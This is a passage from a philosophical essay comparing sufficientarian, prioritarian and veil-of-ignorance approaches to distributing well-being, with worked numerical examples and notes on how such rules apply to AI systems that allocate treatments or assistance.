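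Deveaux reports similar patterns outside health. A 2010 study of 48,641 adults in 33 countries found less trust where incomes were more unequal, after adjusting for average income. A study of homicide and robbery in 39 countries concluded that inequality raises crime. In the United States, more unequal states have more racial discrimination, though discrimination could easily be the cause, since it makes incomes unequal. The evidence gives good reason to expect that large inequalities harm some people who aren't poor. It is less clear how much of the harm would disappear if we changed incomes alone.

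A sufficiency view gives grounds to object to such harm whenever it leaves someone without enough. Suppose 25 units are enough, and a policy would raise one person from 60 to 200. As a result, another person would lose status and political influence and fall from 27 to 24. This is below the threshold, so Crisp's rule rejects the policy, even though the total rises by 137. But if the second person fell from 50 to 47 instead, Crisp's rule would favour the policy, and a pure sufficiency view would give no grounds to object.

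Deveaux's evidence is a stronger objection to a threshold of income than to a threshold of health or well-being. The civil servants in the Whitehall studies had enough income, so a guaranteed minimum income would have done nothing for them. But someone who dies of heart disease at 50 may well have had too little health, or too little well-being over a whole life.

For some goods, whether a person has enough depends directly on what other people have. The philosopher Debra Satz, whose work Deveaux discusses, gives education as an example, because the value of a person's schooling depends partly on how much schooling others get. Children in a segregated school may have competent teachers and adequate books but still lack what they need to take part in society as equal citizens. Political influence is an even clearer case, where having enough may mean having an equal share. If a few rich donors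 decide what a legislature does, everyone else has too little influence, whatever their incomes.

In such cases a sufficiency view can require something close to equality, but, as Knight emphasizes, only because of how the world happens to work. If a more unequal distribution would bring more people up to the threshold, the view would favour it. If Holtug's two groups lived on separate continents and never heard of each other, nobody could lose status, health or political influence because some people lived for 300 years. A sufficientarian who still thought it better for everyone to live for 200 years would have to give up the negative thesis.

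## Where to set the threshold

What a sufficiency view guarantees depends on how much counts as enough. Crisp's rule can choose any of the three plans, because it compares weighted shortfalls first and looks at totals only when the shortfalls are equal. With the square root as the priority function, it works out as follows at four thresholds:

- If 4 is enough, nobody falls short under any plan. The totals decide, and plan A has the largest, 200.
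- If 16 is enough, the first person in plan A falls short by √16 − √4 = 2. Nobody falls short under B or C, and B has the larger total, 165 against 100.
- If 25 is enough, C is best, because it is the only plan that leaves nobody short.
- If 50 is enough, everyone falls short under C, by about 2.07 each and 8.3 altogether. Plan B leaves three people short, by 3.07, 1.07 and 0.07, which adds up to 4.2. Plan A's sum is 9.2, so B is best again.

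The rule chooses plan A for thresholds up to 4, plan B from just above 4 to 16, plan C from just above 16 to about 28.4, and plan B again above that. The change at 16 is abrupt. At a threshold of exactly 16, plan B beats plan C by 65 units of total well-being. At a threshold of 16.01, plan B leaves the first person 0.01 units short, and the rule would choose plan C even if plan B gave the other three people a million units each.

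### Three complaints about thresholds

Critics often call thresholds arbitrary, and they can mean any of three things:

1. No level of well-being is morally special.
2. The level is vague, so nobody can say exactly where "not enough" ends.
3. A tiny difference in well-being shouldn't make a large moral difference.

Vagueness is the easiest to deal with. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, argues that having enough differs from not having enough, just as day differs from night although there is no exact moment when one becomes the other. Timmer points out that after the tsunami of 26 December 2004, nobody needed a precise line to see that many people lacked food, housing and health care. Nielsen (2019), in *What is Wrong with Sufficiency?*, similarly holds that a theory need only identify a range in which a plausible threshold could lie. For borderline cases, Timmer suggests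 treating people as below the threshold, or putting the burden of proof on anyone who claims that these people have enough.

Whether a range for the threshold is precise enough depends on the choice being made. If we know only that it is between 6 and 15, Crisp's rule selects plan B wherever the threshold falls in that range. If the range is 14 to 20, the rule might select B or C. Treating borderline cases as below the threshold then means choosing C, which gives up 65 units to protect the first person, who may already have enough.

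The complaint about tiny differences is more serious. Benbaji describes one person just below the threshold and another well above it. The first person has priority but loses it if their life improves slightly, even though the gap between the two people has hardly changed.

Timmer replies that such sudden changes come from giving some benefits priority over others, which many theories do without a threshold. For example, Rawls gives basic liberties absolute priority over equal opportunity, so a person whose liberties become secure suddenly loses all priority, and may lose opportunities so that other people's liberties can be protected. This is a fair answer to a follower of Rawls. Timmer accepts that it doesn't answer a prioritarian who cares only about well-being, but thinks few theories of justice are that simple. But a theory that includes several goods can avoid sudden changes too, by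 letting the weight of each good decline gradually as people get more of it.

Another reply is that a small change in someone's circumstances can matter a great deal. Davies (2023), in *What Do ‘Humans’ Need?*, observes that obstacles a person can barely manage may differ only slightly from obstacles that overwhelm them. This is a good defence of a threshold for resources or abilities but a poor one of a threshold for well-being, because a small change that transforms a person's life should also change their well-being by a large amount. A priority curve would then reflect the difference without a threshold.

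### What could make a level special

The remaining complaint is that no level is special. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom Benbaji quotes, asks of any proposed threshold, "Why here and not higher or lower?" The most direct answer is to name an aim that we can completely achieve. If justice requires that people be well nourished, Timmer notes, someone who has twice the food they need for that has no further claim to food. Sufficientarians have looked for a similar stopping point that applies to a whole life.

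Frankfurt set the threshold at contentment. As Davies explains, contented people may see that they could be better off, but they have no active interest in becoming so. Robert Huseby adds that they must be content for good reasons, and not, for example, because they have been manipulated. But people adapt to what they have. Someone who has always been poor may be content with very little, while someone used to several foreign holidays a year and a house heated to 30°C may find it intolerable to have any less. Davies proposes giving a complaint more weight when the preference behind it is harder for the person to change, and using contentment alongside other measures. These corrections are sensible, but they rely on a judgement about which complaints are reasonable, so contentment no longer sets the threshold by itself.

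In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp proposes compassion as a "principled and nonarbitrary basis" for a threshold. Crisp considers tying compassion to needs, but thinks it can extend to people whose needs are met. If a rich society includes a group who are very poor but have everything they need, compassion still favours some transfers to them. Crisp suggests that about eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone.

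Present suffering complicates this. Crisp imagines Rich, whose life as a whole is at a welfare level of 100 but who is spending several days dying in pain, at a level of 5. The same money could either relieve Rich's pain or raise another person, Poor, from 30 to 31 for life. Compassion favours helping Rich, so Crisp concludes that we must assess both a person's whole life and how the person is doing now.

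Even if compassion stops at some threshold, it may not justify giving absolute priority to everyone below that threshold. Crisp's spectator feels more compassion the worse off people are, which suggests that the feeling is faint just below the threshold. Faint compassion is a reason to give a little extra weight to people who nearly have enough, as Benbaji's weak version of sufficiency does.

Basic needs depend less on anyone's feelings. Everyone needs oxygen and a certain number of calories, but as Davies says, a threshold of bare survival would class everything else as a luxury. More demanding accounts refer to capabilities, such as being able to plan one's own life. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to do this, but many of them still have good lives because they are happy or have loving relationships. A threshold of autonomy implies that they can never have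 enough. It may also direct help toward making them more autonomous when that would do them no good. Davies concludes that autonomy can be the right threshold for many people but not for everyone.

In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall asks what value reaching a threshold serves, a question that would remain even if everyone agreed on the level. It can't simply be the good of the person who reaches it, because a sufficientarian would give a spoonful of caviar to a hungry homeless person over a wealthy caviar lover even if both might get exactly the same satisfaction from it. It can't be the good of the group either, because with a threshold of 20, sufficientarians prefer (21, 22) to (19, 25), which has the larger total. Nor can it be the virtue of showing compassion, because the outcome also improves when a poor man strikes gold and nobody has shown him any. Segall also considers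 autonomy, desert, fairness and the extra value of helping the worse off, and finds that none of them explains why a particular level should matter. Segall concludes that sufficiency is groundless as a view about which outcomes are better, but leaves open whether it could be right about what people owe one another.

Segall's test is somewhat easier for prioritarians, who pass it just by restating the priority view. Sufficientarians could say that a benefit has extra value when its recipient doesn't have enough, but they must also explain why a particular level counts as enough, since a smooth curve doesn't single one out. Their stronger response is to treat the threshold as a limit on people's duties. For instance, we may owe each other the means to run our own lives without owing every further improvement.

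### Too low or too high

Some thresholds guarantee too little. *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (Nielsen 2017) presents this problem as one half of a dilemma. If meeting basic needs is enough, the view ignores the difference between the super-rich and people who can barely meet those needs. This happens in the example when the threshold is 4, since Crisp's rule accepts plan A, which leaves the first person at 4 and the fourth at 144.

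A high threshold, on the other hand, treats mild dissatisfaction as the same kind of problem as hunger. Suppose 100 units are enough. Crisp's rule gives more weight to the worse off below that level, but if we value each person's units by their square root, raising five people from 81 to 90 still outweighs raising one person from 4 to 16. With a threshold of 25, no number of gains to people at 81 could outweigh that gain to the person at 4. A high threshold therefore weakens the protection of the worst off that made Crisp's rule attractive, and when nobody has enough, the rule gives the same ranking as the priority view. A high threshold also makes absolute priority harder to accept. As Benbaji points out, it is implausible that a small benefit to someone just below a very comfortable level should outweigh large benefits to many people just above it.

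Shields (2017) can accept a low threshold more easily because he rejects the negative thesis. Nielsen objects that Shields must still specify the strength of the reason to give people enough. If other reasons can outweigh it, sufficiency is only one consideration among several. If they can't, Shields's view faces the usual objections to absolute priority. The first option doesn't seem so bad, but then the low threshold settles less than it first appeared to.

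Another solution to the dilemma is to set more than one threshold. Davies notes that sufficientarians want a threshold to mark both where claims are especially urgent and where they end or weaken. One level is unlikely to do both. Davies suggests that a life people can tolerate could mark the lower level, and contentment the upper one. Nielsen (2019) also argues that multiple thresholds solve the dilemma.

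In the example, suppose we first minimize the weighted shortfall from a lower threshold, then the weighted shortfall from an upper threshold of 50, and only then compare totals. With a lower threshold of 4, all three plans tie at the first step, and B wins at the second. Adding the upper threshold therefore changes the choice from A to B. But with a lower threshold of 25, the first step still selects C, whatever the upper threshold is. We now have to justify two thresholds, and Widerquist's objection applies to both.

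There can also be separate thresholds for goods such as health, education and political freedom. This fits the idea that plenty of money doesn't make up for having no political rights. But if a government can bring people up to the threshold in health or in education but not both, the thresholds give it no basis for choosing. Davies admits to having no good answer when making people's lives tolerable conflicts with protecting their autonomy. Nielsen also finds that no existing version of the threshold principle settles how to share burdens among people above all the thresholds, like the two residents who might have to give up well-being for the park.

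### Choosing a level and choosing a curve

Prioritarians face a similar problem because they have to choose γ, the steepness of the priority curve. Crisp rightly calls the weighting of different factors an important open question for them. They also face a version of Arneson's question about thresholds, which is why the curve should be this steep rather than steeper or flatter.

Still, mistakes about the curve tend to be less serious than mistakes about the threshold. Plan C overtakes plan B at a γ of about 3.7, but near that point the two plans are almost equally good on the priority view, so choosing C because of a slight error in γ is only a slight mistake. Under Crisp's rule, if 16 units are enough but we set the threshold at 17, we choose plan C over plan B and give up 65 units in total to help the first person, who already had enough.

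Crisp's rule also needs a curve for people below the threshold. If γ is 4, for example, the rule would choose plan C at every threshold above 16, so it would not switch back to plan B at 50. The rule therefore requires two disputed choices, the threshold and the curve, while the priority view requires only the curve.

Much of the difficulty comes from absolute priority. Suppose instead that each unit below the threshold counts five times as much as a unit above it. Plan B is then best at any threshold from about 13 to 100, so people who disagree widely about what is enough could agree on the plan. They would still have to agree on the weight of five, which is no easier to justify than a value of γ. But anyone who is unsure where to set the threshold has a good reason to prefer a weighted rule like this to Crisp's.

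### Thresholds in a richer society

As a society grows richer, "enough" may come to mean more. Timmer distinguishes absolute thresholds, which don't depend on what other people have, from relative ones, which do. The number of calories a person needs to survive is the same in rich and poor countries, but a poverty line set at a fraction of average income rises as incomes rise.

A relative threshold for well-being has the awkward result that making someone worse off can give everyone enough. Suppose that half the average is enough. Under plan B, (16, 36, 49, 64), the average is about 41, so the first person is below the threshold of 20.6. If we take 37 units from the fourth person and give them to nobody, the average falls to 32 and the threshold to 16. Everyone now has enough, though the fourth person is much worse off and nobody is better off. This is levelling down, which sufficientarians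 usually raise as an objection to equality.

It is more plausible that the income threshold should rise while the well-being threshold stays the same. If employers start to expect more schooling, or public services move online, people need more money to live equally well. A government that froze its poverty line would then guarantee less well-being each year.

Crisp considers whether the threshold for well-being should rise too. He imagines an impartial spectator who knows of trillions of beings whose lives are far better than the best on Earth. Crisp is unsure what the spectator would feel, but still thinks eighty years of high-quality life would be enough. If so, sufficiency gives a society no reason to guarantee more once everyone has such a life, however rich the society becomes. A threshold based on contentment would rise, because people get used to better lives and then expect them.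 But it would rise most for the people who already have most, and Davies accepts that relying on people's own assessments can reinforce existing inequalities. Someone who thinks a guarantee should keep rising simply because society can afford more is probably relying on priority or equality.

### Who should decide

Timmer distinguishes between natural and political thresholds. A natural threshold is a fact we could discover, such as the amount of money at which someone is content. A political threshold is one that people can reasonably agree to use in deciding what they owe each other. Timmer argues that even if a political threshold is partly arbitrary, a fair democratic procedure can set it provisionally, as long as people can challenge the result.

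Researchers can estimate what people need to avoid deprivation or take part in a democracy, and what that costs. But their estimates can't settle whether people owe each other more than help avoiding deprivation, so researchers shouldn't set the threshold alone. The developer of an AI system that guarantees its users a numerical minimum shouldn't set it alone either.

Voting doesn't remove the disagreement, though. Suppose the four people in the example know that Crisp's rule will choose their plan, and they vote on whether 4, 16 or 25 units are enough. If they vote out of self-interest, 16 wins, because it leads to plan B, which would also win a vote on the plans themselves. A threshold of 50 would have led to the same plan, so the voters would have no reason to care whether 16 or 50 better describes having enough. The first person, who would have had 25 units under plan C, is outvoted.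 Timmer's condition that people can challenge the threshold is therefore essential, and it matters most for people who the majority has decided already have enough.

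## Guaranteeing outcomes or guaranteeing chances

So far, we have assumed that whoever is choosing knows what each plan would give each person. An AI system that recommends treatments or invests people's savings can rarely predict this. Each policy it could choose has several possible outcomes, and a policy that gives everyone good prospects may still leave somebody badly off. If we want the system to favour the worse off, or to guarantee everyone enough, we have to decide whether to apply our rule ex ante, to each person's prospects, or ex post, to the distributions that could result.

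Carlie and Dave again face a coin flip that gives one of them 80 units of well-being and the other 20, but this time the alternative is 50 each for certain. The total view ranks the two options equally, because the total is always 100. The priority view ranks 50 each above either result of the flip, but it ranks only outcomes, so it needs a further rule to rank prospects such as the flip itself.

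### Three priority rules for risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three such rules:

- The ex post rule adds up g(w) for everyone in each possible outcome, then averages the totals, weighting each by its probability.
- The ex ante rule works out each person's expected well-being first, applies g to it, and adds up the results.
- The expected-equivalent rule finds each outcome's equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be exactly as good as the outcome if everyone had it. It then averages these levels by probability.

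With the square root as g, the rules score the flip and two certain alternatives as follows.

| Rule | Coin flip | 50 each | 49 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 13.42 | 14.14 | 14.00 |
| Ex ante | 14.14 | 14.14 | 14.00 |
| Expected equivalent | 45 | 50 | 49 |

The ex post and expected-equivalent rules both prefer 49 each to the flip, while the ex ante rule prefers the flip.

The ex post and expected-equivalent rules can rank options differently when people share the same luck. Suppose a coin flip gives Carlie and Dave 80 each on heads and 20 each on tails. The ex post score is still 13.42, so the ex post rule ranks the flip below giving them 46 each for certain, which scores 13.56. But Carlie and Dave get equal amounts in each outcome, so the equivalents are 80 and 20. These average 50, so the expected-equivalent rule ranks the flip above the certain 46, because it penalizes inequality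 but not a risk that everyone shares.

### A conflict no priority rule can avoid

State dominance is the condition that if one prospect has a better outcome than another however chance turns out, it is the better prospect. It is hard to reject, and so is ex ante Pareto, but no priority rule can satisfy both:

1. By the Pigou-Dalton condition, 50 each is better than an 80–20 split, whoever has the 80.
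2. By state dominance, 50 each for certain is therefore better than the flip.
3. Carlie and Dave each have an expected well-being of 50 either way. If expected well-being measures how good a prospect is for someone, ex ante Pareto makes the two prospects equally good, which contradicts the second step.

The same conflict arises without a tie if the certain alternative gives 49 to each, as in the earlier version of this case. With a flatter priority curve, the certain level might have to be closer to 50, but some level below 50 always produces the conflict.

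The ex ante rule gives up state dominance, while the other two rules give up ex ante Pareto.

Parfit (2012) argues in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that giving up ex ante Pareto is acceptable. Suppose Tom is at 10 and Ted is at 80, or the other way round, with equal probability. We can raise either the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Raising the better-off man gives both men slightly better prospects. But if we knew who was at 10, most of us would help him, whether he was Tom or Ted. It would be strange to help the better-off man just because we don't know which of them is worse off. This is a strong reason to prefer the ex post rule when we know that somebody will do badly but not who.

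The ex ante rule does better when a fair chance is what matters. In another of Parfit's cases, Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless doctors cure them, and the doctors can cure only one, who will then live to 80. The ex post rule ranks curing Jack and tossing a coin equally, because either way one person lives to 80 and the other dies at 40. The ex ante rule favours the coin, which gives each of them a life expectancy of 60, and Parfit agrees that the doctors should toss it. However, the ex ante rule would still favour the coin if tossing it delayed the cure and took a year off the winner's life, even though both possible results would then be worse than curing Jack at once.

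Prioritarians can also question whether expected well-being measures how good a prospect is for a person. If the expected square root of well-being is the right measure, 50 for certain is better for Carlie than an even chance of 80 or 20. The ex post rule then satisfies both conditions, and the total view violates ex ante Pareto instead. But this reply works only if the curve used to weigh risks for one person is exactly the same as the curve used to give priority to worse-off people. Someone who gives the worse off priority because their claims are stronger has no particular reason to expect the two curves to match.

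### One person with two possible futures

The ex post rule is harder to defend when a choice affects only one person. *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) uses such cases to object to the priority view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Anandi has an equal chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment and needs treatment before anyone knows which.

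| | If severe | If slight | Expected well-being | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| Treatment for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

The ex post rule favours treating the severe impairment, because 2.323 is more than 2.288. But treating the slight impairment gives Anandi higher expected well-being, and nobody else is involved. The ex ante and expected-equivalent rules both favour that treatment.

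Suppose instead that Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. We can raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. The ex post rule compares the same four numbers as before and favours Bernard. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree with helping the worse-off person in cases like this but think Anandi's case is different. As they argue in *Equality versus Priority* (2018), someone who chooses the better prospect for a single person can later justify the choice as the best for that person on the information available. We could give Anandi this justification even if her impairment turned out to be severe, but we couldn't give it to Bernard, because treating Chimwala never had any chance of helping him.

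One reply is to apply the priority curve only when people's claims compete. Andrew Williams has proposed such a view, which would have us maximize Anandi's expected well-being but still help Bernard. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find it promising, but they point out that it violates separability, because the weight of a benefit to one person depends on whether anyone else has a competing claim.

Parfit instead defends treating Anandi's severe impairment. He argues that when we choose for an unconscious patient whose wishes we don't know, we should be more cautious than the patient would have to be. If the patient is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, we should respect that preference. This argument makes the ex post rule's advice less strange, but it supports caution in general. How cautious we should be when choosing for one person may differ from how much priority we should give one person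 over another.

Parfit also argues that priority matters even where nobody is worse off than anyone else. He compares a world in which fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony with one in which a billion people each suffer for a minute. Neither world has any inequality within it, and the billion suffer more in total (about 1,900 years against 1,500), but Parfit thinks the first world is clearly worse. If he is right, reducing inequality can't be the only reason to give extra weight to the worst lives.

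His proposal is a hybrid in which benefits matter more when people's prospects are worse and also when they actually end up worse off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider this the best of the priority views, but it can still go against a single person's interests. Like the egalitarians in Broome's example, they think it better for Carlie and Dave to win or lose together than for only one of them to win. The hybrid doesn't account for this difference. They therefore prefer an egalitarian view based on the expected-equivalent rule, with an added concern for equal prospects.

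But the expected-equivalent rule violates separability too. Suppose Carlie can have either 48 for certain or an even chance of 80 or 20, and Dave's level is the same whatever happens. If Dave is at 9, the gamble scores 24.8 and the certain 48 scores 24.6, so the rule favours the gamble. If Dave is at 100, the scores are 71.0 and 71.6, so it favours the certain 48. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, defend separability in risky choices with much the same argument as Parfit's about the ancient Egyptians. A system using the expected-equivalent rule would, in principle, need to know how well off everyone is, including people its choice can't affect.

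Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection is a good reason not to apply one priority curve to every risky choice, but it doesn't support the ex ante rule for Carlie and Dave, since one of them is bound to end up far worse off than the other.

### Three kinds of floor

A sufficiency view can likewise apply to either prospects or outcomes. Suppose 30 units are enough. Carlie and Dave's flip gives each of them an expected level of 50, so it meets the threshold for prospects, but it fails the threshold for outcomes because one of them is certain to end up at 20.

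We could require that each person's expected level be at least 30, that nobody fall below 30 in any outcome, or that nobody have more than, say, a 5 percent chance of falling below 30. The table applies these floors to four policies, each affecting two people.

| Policy | Expected level for each person | Floor on expectations | Floor on outcomes | 5 percent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip: 80 for one person, 20 for the other | 50 | Met | Not met | Not met |
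| Long shot: a 1 percent chance of 3,000 each, otherwise 0 | 30 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Rare failure: 100 each, but a 1 percent chance of 10 each | 99.1 | Met | Not met | Met |
| 31 each for certain | 31 | Met | Met | Met |

The floor on expectations is easy to meet but protects people poorly. It allows the long shot, which almost certainly leaves both people with nothing, because a small chance of a huge gain is enough to meet the floor.

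The floor on outcomes protects people fully, but it can require large sacrifices. It allows only the last policy, which gives up about 68 units of expected well-being per person to remove a 1 percent risk. And if every available policy carries some risk of a shortfall, none meets the floor, so we need a fallback rule.

A limit on the probability of falling short allows rare failures, as most of us probably would. But it ignores how far people fall short, so it would permit a 4 percent chance of ending up with nothing and rule out a 6 percent chance of ending up at 29. It also matters whose probability we limit. If a million people each have a 1 percent chance of falling short, everyone is within the limit, but we should expect about 10,000 to fall short. Limiting the chance that anyone falls short would prevent this, but in a large population that is almost as demanding as the floor on outcomes.

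We could also rank policies by their expected shortfall. Adler and colleagues develop an ex post version of Crisp's rule that averages the weighted shortfall across possible outcomes according to their probability, and uses well-being above the threshold only to break ties. This accounts for both how likely and how deep a shortfall would be. However, the rule gives absolute priority to reducing the expected shortfall, so it ranks 31 each for certain above the rare failure, and would do so even if the chance of failure were one in a billion. The ex post priority rule ranks the rare failure higher, even when its curve is very steep. At γ = 4, the rare failure is equivalent to about 45 each for certain under this rule.

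Adler and colleagues prove that absolute priority under risk has another drawback. It cannot be combined with the standard method of giving each outcome a number and averaging those numbers, weighted by probability, if gains to people above the threshold always count as improvements when nobody loses. If such gains have any numerical value, a large enough chance of one should outweigh a small enough chance of a shortfall, but absolute priority rules this out.

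We could keep the averaging method by not counting anything above the threshold. We would then only minimize the expected weighted shortfall, so raising everyone from 31 to 100 would be no improvement. A better way is to replace absolute priority with a fixed weight, as in weighted sufficiency. We should then choose the option that rarely fails over the one that guarantees everyone 31, unless the weight is more than about 340.

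### Testing for averages

The choice of floor affects how a developer should test an AI system. Suppose a system decides which treatment each patient gets, and the developer wants nobody to end up below 30. The developer simulates each patient's case 1,000 times and checks that every patient's average is at least 30. A system that gives every patient an even chance of 80 or 20 passes, with averages close to 50. But each real patient gets only one result, and if the results are independent, about half the patients end up at 20.

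Averages are less misleading when results add up over a person's life. If a system gives someone small pieces of advice every day, good days can make up for bad ones, and the average may be a fair measure of what that person gets. But correct diagnoses in other simulations do nothing for a patient whose cancer was missed.

A developer who wants to protect people from bad outcomes should record how often each patient falls short, and by how much, as well as the average outcome. Testing alone can't confirm that outcomes will never fall below a minimum, because the next run could fail after any number of successes. Testing can support a limit on the probability of a shortfall, but low limits require many runs. To be 95 percent confident that the probability is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent runs with no shortfalls, under conditions like those the system will face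 in use.

Separate records for each patient would also hide how patients' results are related. Carlie's and Dave's records would look the same whether they always won and lost together or one always won when the other lost. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to keep everyone's results from the same run together.

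## What people choose when they do not know their place

Uncertainty can also help us choose the rule itself. The fourth person in the example has an obvious motive for preferring plan A. To rule out motives like this, Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. These people know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, gender, talents, religion or idea of a good life. Rawls argued that the principles they agreed on would be fair, because nobody could tailor them to their own advantage. Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s but reached a different rule.

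### One veil, several rules

Harsanyi's chooser assumes a one-in-four chance of being each person and maximizes expected utility. If utility equals well-being, the expected values are 50 under plan A, about 41 under B and 25 under C, so the chooser takes A. With a fixed number of people, the plan with the highest average well-being also has the highest total. But the argument, like Harsanyi's theorem, doesn't show that utility must equal well-being. If utility is instead the square root of well-being, the expected utilities are 6, 6.25 and 5, and the chooser takes B, which is also the best plan under the priority view with that curve.

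Rawls rejected the assumption of equal chances. The people choosing in his account ask how they would fare in the least advantaged position under each principle, and they choose the difference principle, alongside equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Someone who reasoned this way about the three plans would choose C.

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) quotes a reply from Hare. He says we insure our houses because losing one with no money to replace it would be a calamity, but that this isn't maximin, the policy of making the worst outcome as good as possible. If even the least advantaged would live acceptably, he argues, it makes sense to accept a small loss in that position for a large gain in the others. This suggests that caution behind the veil of ignorance supports a floor more than it supports maximin.

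The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, explains the method. We start with the level the chooser is sure to get, then add each possible gain above it, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that gain. For four equally likely positions, from the worst, w₁, to the best, w₄, this gives

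V = w₁ + r(3/4)(w₂ − w₁) + r(1/2)(w₃ − w₂) + r(1/4)(w₄ − w₃).

The function r expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. The more risk-avoidant the chooser, the less an uncertain gain counts.

| Attitude to risk | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 50.0 | 41.3 | 25.0 | A |
| r(p) = p² | 22.5 | 31.4 | 25.0 | B |
| r(p) = p⁴ | 9.5 | 23.2 | 25.0 | C |
| r(p) = 0 unless the gain is certain | 4.0 | 16.0 | 25.0 | C |

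The first row is Harsanyi's reasoning and the last is maximin. The formula in the second row weights the four positions in the ratio 7:5:3:1, so it is a generalized-Gini rule and violates separability.

Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude. This gives more weight to the worse off but some weight to everyone. We still have to decide which attitudes are reasonable. If p⁴ is reasonable, we should choose plan C, and if p² is the limit, we should choose plan B. Prioritarians have the same difficulty in choosing γ.

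Weithman objects to the assumption of equal chances, which Buchak takes from Harsanyi. Buchak's parties need to know how likely they are to be in each social class, so they must know how many people each class would contain under every principle they consider. Weithman thinks nobody could know this for some principles. Buchak replies that we can suppose the information exists, and that using it wouldn't make the parties less impartial. Weithman answers that the choice of society's most fundamental principles must reflect moral ideals more demanding than impartiality, and that these ideals rule out using the information.

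This objection is strongest against using the method to choose principles for a whole society. It is much weaker when a hospital or an AI system divides something among a known group, because we then know how many people are in each position. Weithman accepts that Buchak's rule may suit some distributive questions.

Another objection to both Harsanyi's method and Buchak's is that they treat a society like one person. Someone might reasonably stake their own future on plan A, but it doesn't follow that the first person in that plan must accept a level of 4 so that somebody else can have 144.

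### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

The philosophers disagree about what an ideal chooser would do, but experiments can test what real people choose. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants, of whom the analysis included the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small cash bonus. The other three members were bots, though in four of the studies the researchers presented them as people. The group's fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest. Participants chose whether it would help "the players who are most disadvantaged" or "collect as many trees as possible". Because the assistant could harvest more in the dense fields, the second instruction favoured players who already had the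 most trees. Participants behind the veil chose before learning which field was theirs, and a control group chose afterwards.

| Study | Participants recruited | Version of the task | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic version | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
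| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Bar charts with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing to help the worst off with and without the veil. If half the control group chose to help them, for example, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 percent of those behind the veil did. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, so the true odds ratio is probably closer to 2 or 3 than to 9. Most participants behind the veil told the assistant to help the least advantaged.

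In the fifth study, participants saw the same kind of bar charts but no description of either rule, and the veil no longer had a clear effect. This complicates the interpretation of the other studies. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to start reasoning morally. The word "disadvantaged" may instead push people toward one answer when they have no personal stake to guide them.

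### Whether the choice lasts, and what explains it

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new position at random and asked which rule they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from people who would now do better under the other rule. In the second study, of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst off, 66 percent kept that rule, compared with 30 percent in the control group. Among people who had chosen to maximize the harvest, the figures were 29 percent after the veil and 33 percent in the control group.

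Weidinger and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's idea that people would continue to endorse principles they had chosen behind the veil. But some people in the control group chose to help the worst off because they were badly off themselves, so we would expect them to switch when their position improved. Nobody behind the veil could have chosen for that reason. The difference may therefore arise because the veil separates fair-minded people from self-interested ones, not because it makes anyone's convictions firmer. The second choice was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping to their principle.

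Attitudes to risk explained little of what people chose behind the veil. In the first study, they accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in choices, and two measures of political orientation accounted for 2.5 and 1 percent. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent. That figure probably overstates the role of fairness, because people explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just helped the most disadvantaged will naturally call the choice fair.

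The low figure for politics is more useful because it suggests that people on the left and right could agree on a rule behind the veil. It is less clear whether they would agree out of fairness or caution. The veil still had an effect in the fourth study, where the other players were bots and there was nobody to be fair to. But Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch whose result caution alone can't explain. Participants behind a veil gave the worst off more priority when the choice affected other people than when it affected only themselves.

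### The missing options

Participants could choose only between a rule that maximized the total and one that helped the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues call the second rule prioritarian, but they also describe it as maximizing the minimum outcome, which makes it closer to maximin than to the priority view.

The choice resembles a vote between plans A and C, without plan B. Supporters of maximin would vote for C, as would prioritarians with γ at 1 or more and sufficientarians who think 16 or 25 units are enough. A prioritarian with γ at 0.5 would vote for A. If a majority chose C, we would therefore know that most people reject the plain total, but not which of the other rules they accept.

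Most importantly, participants could not choose a floor constraint, which would guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximize the harvest. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such a rule, along with equal benefits for everyone and equal time spent helping each person. They had good reason to expect a floor to be popular, because it had won easily in earlier experiments.

### Groups that could choose a floor

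Frohlich and Oppenheimer put groups of five students in a room and asked them to agree on a rule for distributing income among themselves. The students came from universities in Florida, Maryland, Manitoba and Warsaw. They could choose to:

- maximize the lowest income;
- maximize the average income;
- maximize the average after guaranteeing a floor, which the group had to specify;
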